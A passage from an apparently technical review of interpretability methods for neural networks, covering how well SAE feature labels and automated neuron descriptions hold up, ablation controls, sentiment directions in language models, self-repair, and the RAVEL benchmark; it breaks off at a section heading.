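*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) uses Serbian to get pairs of sentences that differ only in alphabet. People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one into the other letter by letter without changing the language, wording or meaning. Karne took 300 sentences and looked for SAE features in the model Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. He kept the features whose automatically written labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", and checked whether they were also active on other versions of the sentence.

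At layer 53 of the model's 62, the features missed 7.3% of English rewordings, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. The gap between English and Serbian is partly due to Karne's selection of features that responded to the English and Russian versions. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this bias. The gap between them was almost absent at layer 16, so it seems to grow as the network processes the text. A label like "Olympic athletes" doesn't indicate that the feature may miss some athletes when the alphabet changes.

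A pair can also use the same word with different meanings. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* tests SAEs on such words and finds that designs with a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity do not necessarily yield features that are easier to interpret.

### An Arabic-script feature, tested over its whole range

Few descriptions have had as thorough a test as one from Anthropic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a small language model that had a single layer of 512 neurons. One feature appeared to respond to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use. To avoid relying on their impressions of a few examples, they gave every piece of text s a proxy score,

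log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)],

which is high if the text is much more likely in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic characters occupy known ranges of Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, so a computer could estimate this score for millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads one at a time).

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. By the formula above, the feature was over 3,000 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other. Precision rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its value exceeded 5, so someone who read only the strongest examples would have seen almost nothing but Arabic. The weak activity matters less than its low precision suggests, because a feature's effect on the output of a one-layer model is roughly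 proportional to its value.

The feature's recall was less impressive. In the examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, it missed the common prefix "al-", meaning "the", and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. When the model split a character into two tokens, the feature typically responded only to the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the proxy was 0.74. A narrower description that excluded these cases might well fit better than "Arabic script".

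Bricken and colleagues also compared the Arabic feature with individual neurons. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic was only a small part of that mixture. In this comparison, the feature clearly fitted its name better than any neuron did. However, they acknowledge that they chose features for which a proxy was easy to compute. Favourable text can't be identified by a range of characters, so a similar test of a sentiment feature would need people or another model to judge every passage, and their mistakes would count against the feature.

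### Features that miss what they should detect

Bricken and colleagues put more weight on precision than on recall, because responding to unrelated things is typically the sign of a polysemantic component. Low recall also matters, since a feature that is active only on harmful requests is of limited use for monitoring if it is inactive on half of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured recall without writing any descriptions. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten more of the same kind, and measured the fraction of these that activated the feature. This fraction averaged between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for SAEs with a million features trained on the same layer of the same model.

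Even some features with good descriptions failed to activate on many of the new texts. In one of the million-feature SAEs, 82 of the 1,347 tested features with a description score of at least 0.9 were active on no more than half of the new texts. The quality of the new texts does not seem to explain these failures. Annotators who did not know where each text came from judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from its real examples, compared with 83% of further real examples.

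One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. A "positive sentiment" feature might similarly fail to activate on praise for books because a "praise for books" feature activates instead. No description of the general feature would then be both simple and complete, and a claim about sentiment would have to be about a set of features.

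Tian and colleagues left out features that were rare or that did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the averages apply mainly to common features that need little context.

### Whether the scores for descriptions can be trusted

A single SAE can have more features than anyone could describe by hand, so language models usually write and grade the descriptions. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard method in 2023 and applied it to about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read the text that activated each neuron most strongly and wrote a description. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

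Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they generated sentences that fitted the description and searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron. Average precision was only 0.50 and average recall 0.64 (the paper swaps the two names, because it treats the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity). GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to days of the week, but it was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. The descriptions did contain some information, since their average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when descriptions were paired with random neurons.

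A poor description can get an excellent score if the test texts rarely expose its mistakes. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of the description is wrong. Five of the ten test texts come from the neuron's strongest examples, so they all contain "2000". The other five are random. If a share p of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of these five does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p for small p. If p is one in a thousand, the test would miss the mistake 99.5% of the time.

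Vague wording makes some mistakes impossible to detect. More than 30% of the descriptions from Bills and colleagues' method contain the phrase "related to". Another description reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether activity on a question mark would confirm or refute it.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scores themselves. Their example is a neuron active on pictures of cats and dogs. The description "animal" is too broad but has perfect precision, while "dog" is too narrow but has perfect recall (this paper also swaps the two names). A sound score should be higher for "pet" than for either. To check this on real neurons, they took a correct set of labels and removed half of them at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. They also added random labels until the set had doubled,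 to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases.

Of 18 scores in use or under consideration, only five fell reliably in both tests: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, and two other measures that combine precision with recall. Precision alone never fell when the team added labels. With the same change, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons when the test texts were a random sample, but for only 60% when half of them came from the neuron's strongest examples, as in Bills and colleagues' method. Many scores failed because most concepts are rare. If a concept appears in one text in a thousand, a description that claims it appears in two in a thousand is still right about 99.9% of texts.

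Most of these tests treat a neuron as either on or off, or nearly so. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) instead show a language model three texts on which a feature has a low, a medium and a high value, and ask it to rank them using only the feature's description. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. They tested this on 80 artificial features, each with a correct description and one that reversed the medium and high cases. The ranking test favoured the correct description for all 80 features, while on/off scoring did so for at most 22.

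In more than 600 SAEs, the features responsible for the largest share of total activity had slightly worse descriptions than the rest, with 61.8% of rankings correct compared with 64.1%. The gap is modest, but it is not visible in an average over all features, and researchers tracing how a model reached an answer will encounter these features most often.

### Scores for the component instead of its description

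If every available description of a neuron is poor, the problem may be the neuron. Two recent measures are meant to capture this by scoring how closely a component matches a concept.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, proposed the Feature Monosemanticity Score. Let a₀ be the accuracy with which the best single feature detects a concept, and a₁ the accuracy of the best remaining feature after its removal. Let G be 1 minus the average gain in accuracy from adding more features to the first. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the score is

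FMS = a₀ × [2(a₀ − a₁) + G] / 2.

A feature scores 1 if it detects the concept perfectly and every other feature is useless for detecting it. An ordinary SAE trained on the model Llama 3 8B averaged 0.27 across toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of private information. Härle and colleagues then trained an SAE with labels, so that one chosen feature would track each concept, and the average rose to 0.52. The score for toxicity rose only from 0.26 to 0.37, perhaps because toxicity covers several things, such as insults and threats.

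If no feature or combination of features could detect a concept better than chance, a₀ and a₁ would both be 0.5 and G would be 1, giving a score of 0.25. The ordinary SAE scored only slightly higher, at 0.27, even though its best features were right about 70% of the time. Redundancy lowered the score, since removing the best feature barely reduced the accuracy. The sentiment neuron would probably score lower for the same reason, because Donnelly and Roegiest found other single units that rivalled it.

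The score measures how far the network's information about a concept is concentrated in one place. Despite its name, it also provides little evidence of selectivity, which depends on whether a feature responds to other concepts too.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE features with raw neurons more directly. For each neuron or feature, they estimated how its values were distributed on each of k classes of text, such as news about sport or business. Their separability score is

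D = √{[H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k},

where f₁ to f_k are the distributions, M is their average and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B on two of the five datasets:

| Dataset | Raw neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
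| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |

SAE features separated the classes better than neurons did on every dataset, but the gain was smallest on the emotions dataset, which is the closest to review sentiment. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring method, which automatically gives a score of 1 to any component that is active on only one class. A feature that responds to a single article in the whole dataset therefore counts as perfectly separable. Sparse features benefit from this far more often than neurons do.

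A simpler comparison in the same study avoids this problem. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active neurons for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the listed neurons appeared in all four lists. For features of the smaller SAE, the figure was about 18%. So SAE features are more selective than neurons on average, but many of the most active ones still respond to all four parts of speech.

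### From what a neuron responds to, to what it does

All these tests concern what activates a component, so a sentiment neuron could pass every one and still have no effect on the reviews the network writes.

Huang and colleagues used patching to look for such effects in GPT-2 XL. In an imagined example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while selected neurons are set to the values they take on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The actual tasks included converting units, comparing numbers, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. On most tasks, patching the neurons with the best-scoring GPT-4 descriptions of the relevant concept worked about as well as patching random neurons. Neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better than random ones.

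Choosing neurons by their measured activity on the relevant words worked much better than either. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activity correlated best with the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. The written descriptions may therefore have failed as much because they were inaccurate as because of any difference between responding to a concept and using it. However, even well-described features often steer a model badly. That 20% is still hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as the neuron's description predicted.

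## What is lost when the component is removed

If a network relies on a neuron to handle sentiment, removing it should damage that ability and leave the network's other abilities intact. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the 2017 sentiment neuron only from a classifier's inputs, so the most informative removal experiments are those on image classifiers and newer language models.

### Ways to remove a component

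The later layers of a network need a number from every neuron, so a researcher who removes a neuron has to replace its output with another number. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average output over a set of inputs, and resampling ablation uses its output on another input chosen at random.

In an invented example, a neuron's value is 6 on favourable reviews and 2 on unfavourable ones, and the network classifies a review as favourable if the value is above 3. Half of the test reviews are favourable.

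| Ablation | Value used | Reviews called favourable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Zero | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| Mean | 4 | 100% | 50% |
| Resampling | 6 or 2, at random | 50% | 50% |

All three ablations reduce accuracy to chance. But a researcher who counted favourable verdicts would conclude from zero ablation that the neuron promotes them, from mean ablation that it suppresses them, and from resampling that it does neither.

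This neuron never takes the value 0 or 4 in normal use, so part of any loss might come from the network's response to an unfamiliar value. Resampling avoids that problem, but half the time it gives the network false information rather than none. That can do extra harm if the rest of the network could have worked out the answer without this neuron.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) compared mean ablation with zero ablation in networks trained to classify small photographs. Mean ablation did significantly more damage. A likely reason is that these units output exactly 0 whenever their input is negative, so 0 is a common output for them, while their average output may rarely occur.

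Researchers can also remove a direction. If d is a direction of length 1 and h is the list of neuron values, then h·d is the amount of activity along d, and the ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·d)d + m d.

Here m is 0 for zero ablation, the average of h·d for mean ablation, or the value of h·d on a random input for resampling. Activity at right angles to d stays the same.

### Double dissociation

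Suppose that removing component A from a language model has the effect in the second row of this invented table.

| | Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 90% | 80% |
| A removed | 60% | 79% |
| B removed | 89% | 55% |

Removing component A may harm sentiment because A serves it, or because sentiment is the more fragile ability and any damage of that size would have affected it first. Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study people with brain damage. They look for a double dissociation, in which damage to A harms task 1 but spares task 2, and damage to B does the reverse. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of people with brain damage confined to the language areas, whose language is impaired but whose arithmetic and general reasoning remain largely intact. This is half of a double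 dissociation, and the other half would be people who lose arithmetic but keep language.

The third row of the table rules out fragility as the whole explanation. Suppose each removal does only general damage, and accuracy on both tasks can only fall as that damage grows. Removing A hurts sentiment more than removing B does, so removing A must do more damage. But removing B hurts arithmetic more, which implies the opposite. This is a contradiction however fast or slowly each ability declines.

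A double dissociation does not show whether component A also serves a third ability that nobody tested. It can also arise by chance in a large search, so the pair needs a fresh test. A task can also appear spared because the model was barely better than guessing before the removal and had little accuracy to lose.

### The dispute over class-selective units

In image classifiers, some units respond mainly to one class of picture, such as dogs. Morcos and colleagues asked whether networks depend on these units more than on others. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

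(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average value on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose. In a network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on ten classes of photographs, it was −0.428, so removing selective units did less harm, though the early layers accounted for most of this correlation. A larger network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, also depended no more on selective units than on others. Morcos and colleagues cited the sentiment neuron as one of the findings that had drawn attention to selective units, and warned that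 studying such units might mislead researchers about how networks work. However, they had tested selectivity only for whole classes, and acknowledged that the results might differ for other features.

Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy hides the losses that matter. They studied a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Even if a network went from classifying one class perfectly to getting every image in it wrong, its overall accuracy would fall by only 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. Overall accuracy therefore barely changes when the harm is limited to a few classes, as it should be when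 the removed unit has a specific role.

For more than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 percentage points. Some of this could be chance, because the largest drop among 365 classes would be noticeable even if removing the unit had no systematic effect. Each class had 200 test images. Suppose removing a unit turns a random 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Average accuracy would stay the same, but the class with the largest drop would typically lose 6 or 7 points.

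Zhou and colleagues ran a suitable control for this, removing random directions, each a mixture of many units, and recording the worst loss for each in the same way. In two different networks, removing single units caused larger worst-class losses than removing random directions. The losses also fell on related classes. Removing the bed unit mainly affected rooms with beds, while removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered performance on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. Together, these two results come close to a double dissociation.

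Another of their experiments is less informative about specificity. For each class, they searched for the units whose removal would most reduce the network's performance on that class. Removing the top five reduced it by about 28 points and removing the top ten by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. But they did not report what happened to the other 364 classes, so the ten units could have been important to many of them.

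*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, a review by Barrett, Morcos and Macke published in November 2018, also considered the loss of accuracy in the worst-affected class. This loss had a significant but weak correlation with selectivity, with a magnitude of about 0.22, so selectivity accounted for roughly 5% of the variation. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly found that some units were important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none. The two sides agreed that single units hardly affect overall accuracy and that some matter a great deal to particular classes, but disagreed about how reliably selectivity identifies the units that matter.

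Ablation cannot show whether a network needed selective units in the first place, because it damages a network that has already learned to work with them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing the training. An ordinary classifier learns by minimising its classification error. They minimised

classification error − α × average selectivity,

so a negative α penalised selectivity and a positive α rewarded it.

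In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a mild penalty on selectivity reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. A second network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity was much more harmful, and a strong reward cut the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy to about 25%.

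Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had only moved their selectivity from single units to combinations of units. They searched for the combinations with the highest possible selectivity and found that the penalty had reduced this maximum as well.

These results show that image classifiers can learn to work without much class selectivity, but an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. For example, a model of product reviews might manage well without a sentiment neuron, while the model from 2017 relies on the one it developed. Training also affects how much a single unit matters. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network with random units in one layer switched off at each step, removing that layer's units caused much smaller worst-class losses.

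### Removing a direction for sentiment

The most detailed removal study of sentiment concerns a direction in transformer language models. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, began with artificial film reviews of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it." They recorded a model's internal values at positive and negative adjectives and looked for a sentiment direction in five ways:

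- **Mean difference** subtracts the average for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones.
- **K-means** sorts the values into two clusters without using labels, and takes the line between their centres.
- **Principal component analysis** takes the direction along which the values vary most.
- **Logistic regression** trains a probe to tell positive from negative, and takes its weights.
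- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** looks for the direction whose patching changes the model's output most.

In GPT-2 small, the five directions were very similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, while their similarity with a random direction was at most 0.024. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the methods had all found approximations of a single direction.

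The direction also reflected negation in a small test of 27 examples. In a sentence such as "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" was negative along the direction at first and became positive in later layers. Such reversals occurred in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method.

To test whether the direction affects the output, the team patched it in Pythia 1.4B. They took phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank that the model had classified correctly and paired them by length. They then replaced one phrase's value along the direction with the other's and checked whether the model's preference between "Positive" and "Negative" reversed. The table shows the best result from any layer.

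| Method | Artificial reviews reversed | Treebank phrases reversed |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

All five directions had far more effect than a random one, even though the team found them using only a few dozen adjectives. But only DAS reached the well-known figure of 53.5%, and the other four methods reversed no more than 17.4% of the treebank phrases. DAS may have come closest to the direction the model uses, or it may have found one that combines sentiment with something else that pushes the output the right way, since its training rewarded any such effect. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and give a model internal values outside their normal range.

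*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), a later version of the paper, gives a further reason to be cautious about treating the five directions as one. In StableLM 3B, the DAS and k-means directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.295, which puts them about 73 degrees apart. They are much more similar than two random directions would be, but they are clearly different components.

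Tigges and colleagues tested removal in Pythia 2.8B, using treebank sentences that contained a comma. When they mean-ablated the DAS direction at every token in every layer, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Accuracy started at 100% because they kept only sentences that the model had classified correctly, so any disturbance could only lower it. This selection does not explain the loss, because removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

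The 2023 paper describes the same result as a loss of 76% of above-chance accuracy. A model that guesses between two answers gets about 50%, so the intact model had 50 points above chance to lose. It lost 38 of them:

(100 − 62) / (100 − 50) = 38/50 = 76%.

Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only "76%" could easily think that accuracy fell to 24%. The 2024 version adds a test on 2,000 full-length IMDB film reviews, where accuracy fell from 100% to 57%, a loss of 86% of the accuracy above chance.

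Removing the direction only at commas lowered the score by 18 points, almost half the drop from removing it everywhere. The model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the comma that follows it, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. A claim about where a model represents sentiment therefore needs to specify positions in the text as well as a direction.

The random directions are an easy comparison because each usually captures very little of the variation in the model's internal values, so removing it barely disturbs the model. A harder comparison would remove a direction that captures as much variation as the component being tested but has a different meaning, such as verb tense.

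Neither the patching nor the removal experiment measured an unrelated ability, and the 2024 version did not add such a test. Removing the sentiment direction might also have made the model worse at grammar or at staying on topic. The closest thing to a check is a steering experiment on GPT-2 small, in which the team started from a single enthusiastic prompt about a film and added increasingly negative multiples of the direction. The continuations changed gradually from positive to extremely negative "without completely destroying the coherence" of the text. This was an impression of the samples, as the team did not score coherence or test another direction for comparison.

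Tigges and colleagues also mention a second direction, which separates emotionally loaded words, positive or negative, from neutral ones. It would make a good near control for the sentiment direction. If removing the sentiment direction also stopped the model from telling loaded words from neutral ones, "sentiment" would be too narrow a name for the sentiment direction.

### Losses hidden by backups

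A component can contribute to a behaviour even if removing it leaves that behaviour unchanged. Suppose a network calls a review favourable if either of two neurons is active, and both are active on every favourable review. Removing one neuron changes nothing, but removing both makes the network call every review unfavourable. Leavitt and Morcos give this kind of redundancy as a reason to distrust experiments that remove one unit at a time. They cite work by Amjad, Liu and Geiger, who confirmed the results of Morcos and colleagues for single units but, when they removed many units together, found signs that selectivity is useful.

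Two components may be redundant if changing both together has more effect than the two separate changes added up. In one patching experiment in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the team gave models a story in which Jack loves parties and had them predict whether an invitation would make him excited or nervous. They then replaced some of each model's internal values with those from a story in which Jack hates parties. In Pythia 2.8B, replacing the values at the words about parties weakened the preference for the right answer by 38%, replacing those at the punctuation weakened it by 37%, and replacing both weakened it by 75%, exactly the sum. In Qwen 7B, the separate effects were 32% and 36%, but the joint effect was 145%, enough to reverse the preference. This suggests that the words and the punctuation could partly substitute for each other in Qwen, though other interactions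 between them could produce the same pattern.

Sometimes a backup component compensates only after the first one is removed. Researchers call this self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues called it the "hydra effect" in a 2023 paper. Suppose a component adds 10 to the model's score for the answer "Positive". When a researcher removes it, a later component adds 7 more than usual, so the score falls by only 3. The removed component then looks less important than it normally is.

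To detect self-repair, the researcher can record the later component's value in a normal run and hold it there during the ablation. The score then falls by the full 10. Both numbers are useful, because 10 is what the component normally contributes and 3 is what the network loses without it. In the experiment about parties, Tigges and colleagues similarly fixed the model's attention pattern, which sets how much it draws on each earlier token. Otherwise the model could have drawn on other tokens instead of the altered punctuation.

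The researchers name self-repair as a possible reason the components they found do not account for all of the model's performance on sentiment, but they did not measure it. In the removal test, later layers could not restore the sentiment direction because the researchers had removed it from every layer. Those layers could still have used other directions, which might partly explain why accuracy fell only to 62% and not to 50%.

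Backups can also make a component look more specific than it is. If a neuron helps with both sentiment and grammar but only grammar has a backup, removing the neuron will harm only sentiment. A control behaviour that is unaffected by an ablation may therefore still depend on the component in normal use.

### General damage that looks specific

The opposite problem arises when removing a component damages the whole model but the researcher tests only one ability. In one example, AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the units whose response to the sentences most exceeded their response to the made-up words.

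Removing the top 0.125% of units, about 160 in a model the size of Llama 3 8B, lowered scores on three language benchmarks by an average of 0.8 standard deviations across ten models. Removing the same number of random units changed scores by only 0.1. With the top 1% of its units removed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". With a random 1% removed, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog."

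Judging the sentiment of film reviews was among the tasks that suffered most. A model that can no longer write a sentence will fail at almost every task, including this one. Someone who had tested only sentiment could therefore have mistaken the removed units for "sentiment units", with a random control to support the claim. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the language units leaves a model unable to do any task that it receives in words, so they could not show the separation between language and other abilities that studies of brain damage have found.

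They also used similar methods to look for units specialised in difficult reasoning and units specialised in understanding other people's beliefs (social units). Removing the reasoning units had the expected effect on mathematics questions in three of ten models, and removing the social units had the expected effect on questions about beliefs in four. Showing a double dissociation would also require testing mathematics questions with the social units removed and questions about beliefs with the reasoning units removed.

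Random units are a weak control here because they are matched on number but not on how much damage removing them does. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) used a stronger control in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They studied neurons that give very different values to similar inputs. They call these neurons "entangled", but they don't mean that two behaviours share a component. In the most entangled 1% of neurons in each layer, they set negative values to zero and left positive values unchanged. Many researchers had assumed that negative values hardly matter.

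This small change made the models much worse at predicting text in general, so a loss of grammar would have proved little by itself. Kong and colleagues therefore made the same change to the *least* entangled neurons, adding more of them until perplexity rose by the same amount. This took about 20% of the neurons in Qwen3 8B, 40% in Llama 3.1 8B and 50% in Mistral 7B.

The next test measured grammar with minimal pairs, such as two sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with the subject. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Changing the entangled 1% of neurons caused large drops in accuracy in all three models, with the smallest drop in Qwen. The perplexity-matched control left accuracy largely unchanged, as did changing a random 1%. In Llama, changing the entangled neurons also harmed the prediction of words such as "the" and auxiliary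 verbs more than the matched control did, but it did no more harm than the control to the prediction of nouns, main verbs or adjectives.

General damage, at least as measured by perplexity, cannot explain this difference. Raj's steering tests similarly hold the damage fixed. The equivalent test for a sentiment neuron would be to remove other neurons until perplexity rises by the same amount as when the sentiment neuron is removed, then compare how much performance on sentiment drops in each case.

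Two kinds of damage can raise perplexity equally and still differ in other ways. Changing half of a model's neurons may make all its predictions slightly worse, while changing 1% may ruin a few of them. A slight disturbance that affects both sentences in a pair equally would raise perplexity but leave the grammar score unchanged. A further control could change another small group of neurons, chosen so that perplexity rises just as sharply. If the model kept its grammar then too, the loss of grammar from changing the original 1% would be harder to blame on the damage being concentrated in a few neurons.

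## What happens to related facts when one is replaced

General damage to a network can look like the effect of removing a component, but it is much less likely to produce a specific mistake that a researcher predicted. Interchange interventions, which copy a component's value from another input, allow such predictions. For example, patching the sentiment direction changed "Positive" to "Negative". Facts about people and places suit this test because each fact has related facts that should stay the same when it is replaced.

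### Giving Paris the continent of Tokyo

The best-known test of this kind comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, a benchmark that shares its first author with the 2023 study of GPT-4's neuron descriptions. It covers 23 attributes of five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The attributes of a city are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. A test of whether a component represents a city's continent has three steps:

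1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the component's value at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but give the component the recorded value at the last token of "Paris". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", not "Japanese".

The answer "Asia" in step 2 could mean that the component carries either the continent or the identity of the city, which later layers use to look up the continent. Step 3 separates these explanations, because if the component carries "Tokyo", later layers will also look up the language, Japanese.

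If the component is a direction d of length 1, the replacement follows the formula for resampling ablation, with Tokyo as the other input. The model's internal values for Paris, h, become

h′ = h + (h_Tokyo·d − h·d)d.

For example, suppose that d is (0.6, 0.8), the Paris vector h is (2, 1) and the Tokyo vector h_Tokyo is (6, 3). The component along d is 2 for h and 6 for h_Tokyo, a difference of 4. So h′ is (2, 1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.4, 4.2), and its component along d is 6, the same as Tokyo's.

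The benchmark has one score for efficacy and one for specificity. For an attribute A,

Cause(A) = the share of questions about A whose answer changes to the other entity's value,

Iso(A) = the share of questions about another attribute whose answer stays correct for the original entity, averaged over all the other attributes,

Disentangle(A) = [Cause(A) + Iso(A)] / 2.

Replacing the whole representation of Paris with that of Tokyo should give a high Cause score, because the model will treat the city as Tokyo and answer "Asia" for the continent. The Iso score will be low, because the model will also answer "Japanese" for the language. If the swap works perfectly and the two cities have nothing in common, Cause is 1, Iso is 0 and Disentangle is 0.5. Changing nothing gives a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, so Disentangle is again 0.5. A useless component would therefore get a Disentangle score near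 0.5.

The Iso score can also hide a serious side effect. A city has five attributes besides the one under test, so an Iso of 0.8 could mean that each of them changes a fifth of the time, or that one always changes and the other four never do.

A researcher could test the sentiment neuron in a similar way. They could record its value while the model reads a favourable review of a kettle, set the neuron to that value while the model reads an unfavourable review of a tent, and check whether the model now treats the second review as favourable but still about a tent.

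### Searching for a component that passes

The strongest methods on this benchmark learn the component from examples of successful replacements. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Tigges and colleagues used to find a sentiment direction, starts with one or more random directions at right angles to each other, together called a subspace. It replaces the values along those directions, lets the model answer, and adjusts the directions to make the desired answer more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed. In the example, DAS minimises

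L_cause = −log P("Asia"),

where P is the model's probability after the replacement. This objective contains nothing about language, so the search is free to choose directions that also turn French into Japanese. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a multi-task version that minimises

L_cause + the average of L_iso over the other attributes,

where L_iso is −log P(the original answer), such as −log P("French").

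They tested both versions on Llama 2 7B, using facts the model usually got right. They intervened at the last token of each entity's name and kept the best layer for each method. The table gives percentages for entities absent from the training data.

| Component | Disentangle, all entities | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole representation | 40.5 | – | – |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
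| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Even the best method scored only about a fifth of the way from a useless component to a perfect one. The SAE features scored about the same as no intervention. For a city's language, they had an Iso of 91.8 but a Cause of only 5.0, so they left the other facts alone mainly because they had so little effect. One likely reason for this small effect is that the team used a classifier to choose the features, which selected them for prediction rather than control.

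Multi-task training greatly improved isolation for cities but lowered efficacy by 16 points, so part of the gain may come from weaker changes. Unseen verbs are an extreme case, where the multi-task subspaces had an average Iso of 90.2 but a Cause of only 8.8. Their Disentangle score was 49.5, lower than the 51.8 for ordinary DAS, which was not trained for isolation.

Replacing the subspace that ordinary DAS found for a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time. Some of this overlap comes from the wording of the answers, since many time zone names begin with a continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai". Multi-task training removed much of the overlap and separated language from continent well. But none of the five methods trained with labels, including multi-task training, could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude.

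### Isolation as a finding and isolation as a goal

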